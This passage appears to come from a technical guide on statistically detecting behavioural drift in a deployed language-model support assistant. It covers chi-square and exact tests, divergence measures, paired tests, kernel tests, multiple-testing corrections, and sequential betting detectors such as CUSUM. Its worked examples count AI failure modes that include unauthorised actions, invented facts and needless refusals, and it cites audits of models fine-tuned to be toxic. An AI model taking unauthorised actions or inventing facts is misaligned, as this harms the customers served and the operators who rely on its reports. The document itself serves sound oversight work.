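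A probability like 4 in 100 million is accurate only if conversations are independent and random sampling is the only source of noise. Null tests, which compare two periods of real traffic from an unchanged assistant, can check these assumptions. If the statistic in these tests averages 6 instead of 3, something else, such as server load, is adding variation. Dividing the original statistic by 2 roughly corrects for this. The result is 18.7, with a probability of about 3 in 10,000, which is still strong evidence of a change.

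### Small counts

The chi-square probabilities are approximate. The University of Vermont's *Randomization Tests for Contingency Tables* describes them as quite good when every cell has an expected count of at least 5. In the earlier example, gift-card conversations produced 4 failures in one month and 16 in the next. Dividing those 20 failures among four failure modes would leave most cells with expected counts below 5.

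The alternative is to shuffle the data. *Exact Inference for Categorical Data* (Mehta and Patel, 1997) bases a family of tests on rearranging a table while keeping its row and column totals. The operator lists every failure with its mode and month, shuffles the month labels at random, and recalculates the statistic. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a statistic at least as large as the one from the real data. As with resampling, the shuffle has to keep each customer's failures together.

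For a single failure mode, an exact test is simple. Suppose the operator grades equal numbers of conversations in both months and finds no unauthorised actions in the first and five in the second. If nothing has changed, each of the five was equally likely to fall in either month, so the chance that all five fall in the same month is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. With six, it would be about 3%. A test at the conventional 5% level therefore requires six to detect a change, but someone should read the five conversations anyway.

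### How large the change is

A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as on the size of the change. An operator with 16,000 failures a month, instead of 160, would get the same chi-square statistic if the shares shifted by only one-tenth as much. Refusals would fall from about 39% of failures to 36%, which hardly anyone would notice. The operator therefore needs a separate measure of how large the change is.

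The total variation distance between two profiles is half the sum of the differences between their shares:

$$TV = \tfrac12 \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of failure mode *i* in the two months. The differences are 25, 6.25, 18.75 and 12.5 percentage points, so the distance is 0.31, equivalent to relabelling 50 of the 160 failures. Even if the assistant had not changed, sampling variation would produce an average distance of about 0.07 with 160 failures in each month. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues propose reporting the overlap between two distributions because it is easy to interpret. For failure categories, the overlap is one minus the total variation distance, or 69% here.

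The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each profile with their average, $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$:

$$JS = \tfrac12 \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical profiles and 1 bit for profiles with no failure mode in common. For the support assistant's two months it is 0.087 bits, which is how much information the mode of one failure gives, on average, about which month the failure came from. Total variation is usually better for reports, because "50 of 160 failures" is easier to explain to a manager.

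Banks commonly use a third measure, the population stability index (PSI), to check whether current borrowers still resemble those on whom a credit model was built:

$$PSI = \sum_i (p_i - q_i) \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It comes to 0.50 for the support assistant. The usual rule of thumb treats a value below 0.10 as little change, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 as moderate change, and anything higher as a reason to act. These limits ignore the size of the sample. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the approximate distribution of the index when nothing has changed: a chi-square variable multiplied by (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *n* and *m* are the two sample sizes. For four failure modes, this gives:

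| Failures in each month | Average PSI with no change | Exceeded 5% of the time with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1,600 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

With 40 failures a month, an unchanged assistant would be rated as showing at least "moderate" change in 57% of comparisons and as needing action in 17%. With 1,600 failures a month, an index of 0.05 would be overwhelming evidence of change, but it would fall below the rule's limit for "moderate" change. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) makes the same criticism of the fixed limits. But du Pisanie and colleagues point out that p-values are of doubtful use in very large samples, so there is still a case for a limit on the size of the change. The operator should base that limit on how much change would matter to customers, and apply it only after testing whether the difference could be due to chance.

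Once the thresholds account for sample size, the choice of measure matters less. Karasan and Hekimoğlu's formulas convert each measure to the chi-square scale. The support assistant's PSI becomes 39.7 and its Jensen-Shannon divergence 38.5, close to the 37.3 from the ordinary test. In their simulations with ten categories and 200 observations in each sample, the false alarm rate was 5.6% for PSI and 4.3% for Jensen-Shannon, and the two measures detected a modest shift 32% and 27% of the time, respectively. With 1,000 observations in each sample, both detected it about 96% of the time. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend having at least 400 observations per sample when using the chi-square thresholds, and using a shuffling test when some categories are sparse.

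Jensen-Shannon and total variation can still be computed when a failure mode appears for the first time in month two. PSI is undefined in that case because it divides by the mode's share in month one, which is zero.

Some bank procedures, including those du Pisanie and colleagues review, also treat the baseline shares as known exactly. That is reasonable if the baseline is very large. For the support assistant, treating month one's counts as the exact expected counts would raise the chi-square statistic from 37.3 to 107, because the calculation would leave out the noise in month one.

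### The same inputs on two versions

Probe sets call for different tests. If an operator runs the same 1,000 questions through an old and a new version, the two sets of results aren't independent. McNemar's test deals with this by using only the items that flipped. If *b* items went from right to wrong and *c* went from wrong to right, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

with 1 degree of freedom. When the two versions are equally accurate, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin.

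Suppose the old version got 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the new version did worse on 85 questions and better on 55. Accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. A test that treated the two scores as independent would give a p-value of about 0.10, while McNemar's statistic is 30²/140 = 6.4, with a p-value of about 0.01. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version of McNemar's test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly and tests only for deterioration. On 25,282 benchmark questions, it detected a drop of 0.79 points in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that stored some of its intermediate calculations at lower precision. An equally good model would show so large a drop about 2 times in 100,000. The lower-precision version still did slightly better on one of the six benchmarks.

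McNemar's test can't detect changes that cancel. If 70 of 1,000 items go from right to wrong and another 70 go from wrong to right, *b* − *c* is zero and so is the statistic, even though 14% of the answers have changed.

The flip rate does reveal this change, but an unchanged model also flips some results. Kübler and colleagues reran their baseline with the same command and found that 1.3% of results flipped. Changing the serving software, the number of graphics processors or their type, which in theory should not affect the answers, flipped 2.4–2.8%. They criticise Dutta and colleagues for proposing flips as a measure of damage without allowing for this. In their own tests, one compressed model flipped 8.7% of results with no detectable loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and got significantly worse. They conclude that there is no principled way to set up a null hypothesis about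 flips.

That conclusion is too strong for drift monitoring, because a null test provides the missing comparison. The operator runs the old version twice and the new version once, then counts the items that differ between the two old runs and those that differ between the first old run and the new one. If nothing has changed, the second old run and the new run are interchangeable, so McNemar's test also works on these two lists of flips. With 28 flips between the old runs and 140 between the first old run and the new one, the statistic is at least 112²/168 = 75. The model with 8.7% flips had clearly changed too, but Kübler and colleagues wanted to know whether it had got worse, and on average it had not.

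Bowker's test extends McNemar's to more than two categories. Suppose a grader sorts the answers to the 1,000 questions like this:

| Old version | New: correct | New: needless refusal | New: invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 730 | 10 | 60 |
| Needless refusal | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Invented fact | 20 | 5 | 60 |

Both versions get 800 right, with 70 flips each way. Bowker's test compares the moves in each direction between every pair of categories:

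$$\sum_{i<j} \frac{(n_{ij}-n_{ji})^2}{n_{ij}+n_{ji}} = \frac{(10-50)^2}{60} + \frac{(60-20)^2}{80} + \frac{(25-5)^2}{30} = 60$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of items that moved from category *i* to category *j*. There are 3 degrees of freedom, one for each pair of categories, and the p-value is below one in a trillion. The three terms also show how the answers changed. Most items that moved between refusals and correct answers became correct, most that moved between correct answers and invented facts became invented, and most that moved between refusals and invented facts became invented. Bowker's test can't detect moves that balance within every pair, so comparing flip rates is still useful.

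McNemar's test uses only the items that flip between right and wrong, so Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping items that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original Llama model ten times with some randomness on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and removed the questions that never flipped. This almost halved the set and kept 86–89% of the flips in two compressed models. Dropping these items makes sense for testing compression, which mostly disturbs answers that were already uncertain. It is riskier for monitoring a provider's updates, which can break things that have always worked. An operator who trims a probe set should keep important items such as identity checks.

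### Outputs without categories

Sometimes there are no failure labels to count, either because nobody has graded the answers or because the codebook doesn't yet cover what has changed. The operator can still test whether two collections of text came from the same source. A common tool is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a function *k*, called a kernel, to score how similar two outputs are. If *x* and *x′* are outputs from the old period, and *y* and *y′* are outputs from the new one, then

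$$MMD = \text{mean } k(x,x') + \text{mean } k(y,y') - 2\,\text{mean } k(x,y)$$

Some papers call this quantity the squared MMD. If the system hasn't changed, an old output resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the three terms cancel on average. Suppose two old replies to a question are "yes you can" and "yes you may", and two new replies are "no you cannot" and "no you mustn't". With a kernel that counts matching words in the same position, the two old replies share two words, as do the two new ones, and each old reply shares only "you" with each new one. The discrepancy is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. With a realistic number of replies, the operator finds the p-value by shuffling the old and new labels, as in the test for small counts.

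Comparing failure profiles is a special case of the kernel test. If the kernel is 1 when two failures have the same label and 0 otherwise, the discrepancy equals the sum of the squared differences between each label's share of failures in the two periods. The choice of kernel therefore determines which changes the test can detect.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used MMD to check whether companies selling access to Meta's open Llama models were serving the models Meta had released. Their kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token, or the same character when the provider returns plain text. They first tried the test on models they had quantized or made to add a hidden watermark to their text. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test detected these alterations with a median power of 77%. It could also detect that a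 model had been lightly fine-tuned on code by examining the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles.

They then tested 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. Some of the differences were as large as those between separate models. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

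The test also picked up differences in how models fail. Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B and a 4-bit copy both scored below 10% on a set of programming problems, but the discrepancy between their outputs was large. Perplexity's version wrote plausible but wrong code, while the 4-bit copy produced strings of nonsense, such as a word followed by a row of exclamation marks.

MMD can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless rewording, so a positive result is a reason to grade some of the outputs. A negative result is weak evidence that nothing has changed. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the test had less than 20% power to detect quantized versions of smaller models, and that differences in serving software could trigger it. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) consider it too expensive for continuous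 monitoring because it needs so many queries.

The test also averages over prompts, which dilutes a change confined to one scenario type. Running it separately on important scenario types avoids this but adds to the number of tests.

### Many slices at once

An operator who tracks 50 slices and tests each at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a month. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%. Checking the same slices every month adds more false alarms, and controlling these requires sequential tests.

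The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 50 slices, each has to reach the 0.1% level, which means a difference of 3.29 standard errors instead of 1.96. When gift-card accuracy fell from 90% to 60% on 40 conversations in each month, the difference was

$$z = \frac{0.90 - 0.60}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 / 40}} = 3.1$$

standard errors, where 0.75 is the average accuracy over the two months. An operator who watched only gift cards would have been confident of a change, but the same result falls just short when gift cards are one of 50 slices. With 200 conversations in each month, *z* would be 6.9, far above the threshold. A quota for gift cards is therefore more useful than a cleverer correction.

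Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with 0.05 × *k*/50. It then flags every slice up to the last one that passes. Suppose the five smallest p-values in a month are:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
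|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 3 (gift cards) | 0.0019 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.0035 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Bonferroni flags one slice, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four, including gift cards. The Holm procedure, a slightly more powerful refinement of Bonferroni, would also flag only one. Benjamini–Hochberg, which controls the false-discovery rate, suits a monthly review in which someone reads a few conversations from each flagged slice, so a false alarm wastes perhaps an hour. Bonferroni or Holm is more suitable when an alarm triggers something disruptive, such as rolling back a release.

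The operator can give some slices a larger share of the 5 percentage points than others. For example, it could reserve 2 points for the three scenarios that could do the most harm and divide the other 3 among the remaining 47. If gift cards were one of the three, their limit would be 0.02/3 = 0.0067, and the fall on 40 conversations would easily meet it. This is legitimate only if the operator chooses the three scenarios before seeing the results.

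Partial pooling adjusts the estimates instead of the thresholds. It assumes that the true changes in all the slices come from a common distribution, and it pulls noisy estimates toward the average. If the average change is zero, a measured change *d* with standard error *s* becomes

$$d \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

where *τ* is the typical size of true changes across slices, estimated from all 50. If *τ* is 5 points, the 30-point fall in gift-card accuracy, with a standard error of about 9 points, shrinks to about 7. With 200 conversations in each month it would shrink only to about 18.

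Partial pooling is a good way to rank slices and to avoid exaggerating the change in the one that looks worst. But it works poorly when one scenario gets much worse and the other 49 stay the same, because the model assigns a low probability to a 30-point fall. Using a distribution that allows for occasional extreme changes reduces this problem. Even so, it is better for estimating the size of changes than for deciding whether to raise an alarm.

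A single test can also check all the slices together for any change. Kübler and colleagues compare three ways to do this: a test that pools all the flips, one based on the task with the strongest evidence of a drop, and Fisher's method, which combines the p-values from every task. Pooling works best when a model gets slightly worse at everything, and the strongest-drop test works best when it gets worse at one thing. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, pooling gave a p-value of 0.21, while the strongest-drop test gave 0.014. Raising an alarm whenever any of the three tests is significant at 5% could increase the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%.

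*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach for models that predict outcomes such as hospital readmissions. Its method, SHIFT, tests whether performance has dropped by more than a chosen tolerance in any subgroup above a chosen minimum size. SHIFT doesn't require a fixed list of slices, and it needs less data than identifying the whole affected subgroup would. It averages performance within each subgroup, so a large drop in a small subgroup keeps its full size, whereas MMD would dilute it.

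### How many items a test needs

To compare two failure rates from separate samples, with an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the 5% level, the operator needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

items in each period. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

- A rise from 5% to 10% takes 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09)/0.05², or about 430 items per period.
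- A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% takes 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.002991)/0.002², or about 7,800.

The second rise is proportionally larger, but detecting it takes 18 times as many items because failures are rare. A sample of 7,800 conversations per period would contain only about 8 failures before the change and 23 after. Correcting for 50 slices raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.29, and detecting the first rise then takes about 940 items per period.

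Running the same inputs in both periods reduces the number. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, subtracts

$$2\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

from the expression in square brackets, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two versions' results on the same item. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 230 items instead of 430. On 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, the paired formula typically required less than half as many questions as the unpaired one.

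Kotawala warns against taking the sample size that several common calculators return for two independent groups and multiplying it by (1 − *ρ*). Distinguishing accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3 requires 1,028 items, but this shortcut gives 515 with three of the five calculators and formulas tested.

Many published comparisons are too small even without this mistake. Kotawala found that 11 of the 40 leaderboard comparisons had too few questions for 80% power to detect a gap of the size displayed. A comparison can also be statistically significant and still be too small. A gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions had a p-value of 0.049, but reliably detecting a gap that small would take about twice as many questions. An operator who sees a result like this in monitoring should collect more data before acting on it, unless the possible harm is serious.

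### When no failures appear

If the operator grades 2,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no unauthorised actions, the true rate may still be above zero. The highest rate *p* that would produce no cases in a sample of *n* conversations at least 5% of the time is the solution of $(1-p)^{n} = 0.05$, which is about 3/*n*. For 2,000 conversations, this limit is 0.15%. A company that handles 100,000 conversations a month could therefore have up to 150 unauthorised actions a month and still plausibly find none in the sample. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations with no cases.

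Two months with no observed failures are also weak evidence that nothing has changed. If the failure rate rose tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a sample of 2,000 would still contain no failures about 14% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every case. If it catches only 40%, the upper limit rises from 0.15% to about 0.37%. The limit applies only to the population the operator sampled, so finding no failures on a probe set doesn't establish an upper limit on the rate among customers.

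Grading only conversations in which the failure can occur gives a tighter limit for the same amount of work. If 5% of conversations involve a refund, finding no unauthorised refunds among 2,000 of them would put the upper limit at 0.15% of refund conversations, or 0.0075% of all conversations. For the company with 100,000 conversations a month, that is at most 7 or 8 unauthorised refunds a month. Having a program compare every refund with the company's rules may take even less work, and it removes the need to sample.

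## Watching a live stream without piling up false alarms

An operator who compares each week with the baseline at the 5% level will probably raise at least one false alarm within a year. If the weekly tests are independent and the assistant never changes, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%, and the expected number of false alarms is 2.6. Rerunning one test on all the data so far makes false alarms build up more slowly, because successive tests share data. But with enough repeats, an unchanged assistant will still eventually cross the 5% threshold by chance.

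A Bonferroni correction for 52 weeks means testing each week at the 0.1% level, but it still tests each week separately. A change that shifts the weekly result by one standard error would trigger an alarm in only about one week in a hundred, although pooling nine such weeks would give a shift of three standard errors. It is better to accumulate evidence from week to week.

### Average run length and detection delay

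Engineers have worked on detecting changes in live data without too many false alarms since the 1920s, originally to monitor factories. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) describes the two usual measures of a monitoring method. The average run length is how long the method runs, on average, before a false alarm if nothing changes, and the detection delay is how long it takes to raise an alarm after a real change.

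A stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. A weekly test at the 5% level has an average run length of 20 weeks, meaning that when nothing has changed, it raises a false alarm about once every 20 weeks. If a change moves the weekly result by two standard errors, the test has about a one-in-two chance of catching it each week, so the average delay is 2 weeks. At the 0.1% level, the average run length is 1,000 weeks and the average delay for the same change is 10 weeks.

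Methods that accumulate evidence offer a better trade. For long run lengths, the shortest achievable delay is about

$$\frac{\ln(\text{average run length})}{D}$$

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old, per observation. Because of the logarithm, doubling the average run length adds only 0.69/*D* observations to the delay.

### Testing by betting

One way to accumulate evidence is to imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on how the grader will label each conversation. The odds are fair if the assistant hasn't changed, so the gambler can't expect to make money. Large winnings are therefore evidence of a change.

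Suppose invented facts normally occur in 2% of refund conversations, and the operator is worried about a rise to 5%. Each conversation multiplies the gambler's wealth by the outcome's probability at the 5% rate divided by its probability at the 2% rate. An invented fact multiplies it by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and any other outcome by 0.95/0.98 = 0.969. If the true rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969 = 1, so the bet is fair.

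The operator raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 20. Under Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that an unchanged assistant ever triggers the alarm is at most 1/20, however long the test runs and however often the operator checks it. This is because no stopping rule can raise the average wealth from fair bets above 1. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, and does so with probability *P*, the average is at least 20*P*, so *P* can't exceed 1/20. To keep the false-alarm probability to at most α, the operator sets the threshold at 1/α.

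If the true rate has risen to 5%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$0.05 \ln 2.5 + 0.95 \ln 0.969 \approx 0.0163$$

per conversation, and reaching 20 takes roughly ln 20/0.0163 = 184 conversations. The true average is a little higher, because the last invented fact usually carries the wealth past 20. For an 80% chance of an alarm, the operator needs about 300 conversations, whereas a single one-sided test against a known 2% would need about 190. The difference is the price of being able to look after every conversation.

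The bet also has to assume roughly the right change. At a true rate of 10%, the wealth would reach 20 in about 47 conversations, but at 3% it would shrink, and the operator would probably never notice the rise. The usual remedy is to split the initial wealth among several gamblers who suspect different rates, such as 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%, and track the total, which is still a fair bet. The gambler who suspects 5% starts with a quarter of the money and has to multiply it by 80 to reach 20, which takes about 270 conversations instead of 184.

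### Betting on the shape of the failures

Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, extend this idea to several categories. Their test is the most direct tool for a failure profile that changes shape while the total stays the same. The gambler now bets on the mode of each failure and learns from the failures so far. With four failure modes, the predicted share of a mode is

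$$\frac{1 + \text{failures of this mode so far}}{4 + \text{all failures so far}}$$

and each failure multiplies the wealth by its mode's predicted share divided by its baseline share. In month one, invented facts made up 12.5% of the support assistant's failures. If the first failure of month two is an invented fact, the wealth goes from 1 to 0.25/0.125 = 2. The prediction for invented facts then rises to 2/5, so another one would multiply the wealth by 0.4/0.125 = 3.2. A refusal as the first failure would have halved it, because refusals had a baseline share of 50%.

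After *n* failures, of which $S_i$ belong to mode *i* with baseline share $\theta_i$, the wealth is

$$\frac{3!\; S_1!\, S_2!\, S_3!\, S_4!}{(n+3)!} \times \frac{1}{\theta_1^{S_1}\theta_2^{S_2}\theta_3^{S_3}\theta_4^{S_4}}$$

Suppose the first 32 failures of month two arrive in that month's proportions: 8 refusals, 8 formatting errors, 10 invented facts and 6 unauthorised actions. The wealth would pass 20 after about 24 failures, less than a week into the month, and reach about 125 after all 32. As with the chi-square test, the operator can add successful conversations as a fifth category.

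A gambler who knew the new shares in advance would need only about 11 failures, so having to learn them roughly doubles the delay in this example. Lindon and Malek suggest starting with predictions close to the baseline shares when the operator expects small changes. In their simulated example, the baseline shares were 10%, 40% and 50%, the true shares were 10%, 30% and 60%, and the test rejected the baseline after 144 observations.

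### When the baseline is an estimate

These calculations treat the baseline as known, but the support assistant's baseline shares are estimated from only 160 failures. The true shares will differ slightly from these estimates, and a test that runs for long enough will detect the difference. With this baseline, the multinomial test would more likely than not raise a false alarm within about a year.

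For a single failure mode, the operator can bet against the highest plausible baseline rate. If the 2% came from 40 cases in 2,000 conversations, a 95% upper limit is about 2.6%. An invented fact then multiplies the wealth by 0.05/0.026 = 1.92 instead of 2.5, and detecting a rise to 5% takes about 330 conversations instead of 184. The chance of a false alarm is at most about 10%, with 5% from the test and 5% from the chance that the true baseline rate exceeds the limit.

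*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses a similar correction for numerical scores, such as a model's confidence. The method converts each new score to its rank within a fixed reference set, from 0 to 1, so the average rank is about 0.5 if nothing has changed. The gambler bets on the rank being high or low, and the method deducts an amount from every bet to allow for error in the reference set. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, the simplest version of this deduction is about 0.043, so the test can't reliably detect a rise in the average rank from 0.50 to 0.53. A larger reference set reduces the deduction.

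Ignoring estimation error can break the false-alarm guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested monitors that judge individual responses as a model writes them. One betting monitor that used probability distributions learned from data exceeded its false-alarm limit on a Mistral model at the strict limits of 5% and 10%. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates an operator who audits some releases of a language-model system and bets on whether its offline tests still predict real results. The false-alarm rate was 2.5%, within the 5% limit, and the monitor caught 96% of simulated failures. But the bound assumes that the operator fixed the model's parameters in advance, and a real operator would have to estimate them.

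### Changes that come late

A betting test that began long before the change reacts slowly, because the gambler has usually lost most of its wealth by then. Fair bets keep the average wealth at 1, but rare lucky runs account for that average, and the typical gambler loses nearly everything. In the 2%-to-5% example, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.012 per conversation on average while the rate is 2%. After 1,000 conversations at that rate, the wealth is typically around 0.000005, and returning to 1 takes about 750 conversations at 5%.

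The multinomial test has a related problem. After ten unchanged months, its predictions are based on 1,600 old failures, so new failures barely change them. If the profile then shifted to that of month two, the test would need about 275 failures instead of 24 to raise an alarm.

CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by topping up the gambler's wealth to 1 whenever it falls below that. If $L_n$ is the multiplier from conversation *n*, the statistic is

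$$M_n = L_n \times \max(M_{n-1},\, 1)$$

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure instead adds a new gambler with a wealth of 1 before every conversation, so the statistic is the combined wealth of all of them:

$$M_n = L_n \times (M_{n-1} + 1)$$

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both add money to the bettor's wealth as they run, so Ville's guarantee no longer applies, and either will eventually raise a false alarm even if the assistant hasn't changed. Both are e-detectors, which means that while the assistant is unchanged, the statistic's average value under any stopping rule is at most the average number of observations made by then. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) prove in *E-detectors* that with a threshold of 1/α, the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least 1/α. With the same threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts never raises an alarm later than CUSUM, so Shin and colleagues recommend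 it when the operator can't calculate a lower threshold for CUSUM that keeps the same guarantee.

Classic CUSUM requires the exact distributions before and after the change. An e-detector can work with a range of baselines, such as any rate up to 2.6%, and the average of several e-detectors aimed at different changes is also a valid e-detector. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, defining the baseline as any average margin of −1 point or worse and requiring an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

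An operator who wants to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm can also use restarts, provided that the new gamblers share a fixed budget. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, give the gambler who starts at observation *k* a share of the wealth proportional, in one simulation, to $k^{-1.1}$. The shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality applies to the total. The table compares the methods on a rise from 2% to 5%, giving the approximate number of conversations between the change and the alarm:

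| Unchanged conversations before the rise | One gambler, threshold 20 | Restarts with shared wealth, threshold 20 | CUSUM, threshold 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 330 | 620 |
| 1,000 | 930 | 800 | 620 |
| 10,000 | 7,600 | 950 | 620 |

The first two methods have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM runs for an average of at least 24,000 conversations before raising one, which is a year if the operator grades 2,000 a month.

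With shared wealth, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and Liu and colleagues prove that no method with the same lifetime guarantee can avoid this growth. In their measurements, the median delay of an existing betting test without restarts grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 unchanged observations. Their restarting version detected changes two to five times faster when they came after 4,000 to 8,000 observations. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas report a speed-up of about 350 times for the latest changes in their simulation, using a fixed betting rule. That figure depends on the time before the change, because the delay of the method they compare against grows in proportion to it.

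A support assistant may run for years, and its operator can usually tolerate one false alarm a year. An average run length is then the better guarantee, because the detection delay doesn't depend on when the change occurs. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that a detector with a long average run length can still raise frequent early alarms. Their detectors therefore also limit the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* observations to *m* divided by the guaranteed run length. For a run length of 24,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first month is at most 8%.

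After an alarm, the operator investigates and restarts the test. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that restarts automatically. It repeatedly samples a language model's answers to fixed prompts and accumulates evidence of change. Most of the staged changes triggered an alarm at the next sample, but detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 samples of 800 requests each. After each alarm, the latest sample becomes the new baseline, so an operator who copies this method still needs to keep the original baseline.

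### The behavioural shift auditing test

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting to a direct comparison of two model versions. Their test needs only the ability to send prompts to both versions and a scoring function that rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. It repeats these steps:

1. Send the next prompt to the baseline version and the current version, and score both answers. Call the scores *b* and *b′*.
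2. Feed both scores to a small neural network φ, trained on earlier prompts to give higher values to the baseline's scores than to the current version's. Its outputs stay between −½ and ½.
3. Multiply the wealth by

$$\frac{1 + \varphi(b) - \varphi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, report a change. Otherwise, retrain the network with the new scores included and continue.

Each bet must come before the network trains on the new scores, or the bet wouldn't be fair. If the versions behave alike, φ(*b*) and φ(*b′*) are equal on average, so the bet has no expected profit.

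The tolerance ε sets how much change the operator will accept. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between two versions as the largest average gap, φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*), any allowed network could find. If that distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than the divisor $e^{\epsilon}$, so the bet is not profitable on average. With ε at 0.0038, dividing by $e^{\epsilon}$ at each prompt shrinks the wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts, and only a distance larger than ε can make the wealth grow on average.

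In the toxicity experiments, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on unsafe answers and saved ten copies of each as training progressed. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama copies closest to the original in almost 80% of 48 runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect copies that had changed more. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false-positive rate stayed below 5% for all three models.

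They also compared the betting test with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions, which they reran after every batch of 25 prompts. In 24 runs per model, the repeated test raised false alarms in two runs (8.3%) on each of two models and in none on the third. The betting test raised a false alarm in one run (4.2%) on one model and in none on the others. With so few false alarms, this comparison is much weaker evidence for the betting test than the mathematical guarantee is.

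To test the tolerance, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, and all five copies became more toxic. The copy trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences changed more than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. With ε at 0.0038, the distance that changing the sampling settings alone produced, the test detected all five copies in every run of up to 4,000 prompts. The test detected the copies less often as ε approached each copy's estimated distance from the original. For one copy, it still reported a change in 3 of 24 runs at two values of ε above that distance. Chance or an error in the estimated distance could explain this.

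In the translation experiment, ε was the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, scored 0.297 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, while Llama 3 8B scored 0.168. The test reported a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. With larger Aya and Llama models, it reported none in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although Aya scored 0.123 and Llama 0.079. Worked examples alone had raised the larger Llama's score to 0.121, so the tolerance was wide enough to cover a gap of that size. An operator who sets ε this way should check what other changes the test would miss. The distance is also hard to interpret on its own, because its estimate depends on how much data the network has trained on.

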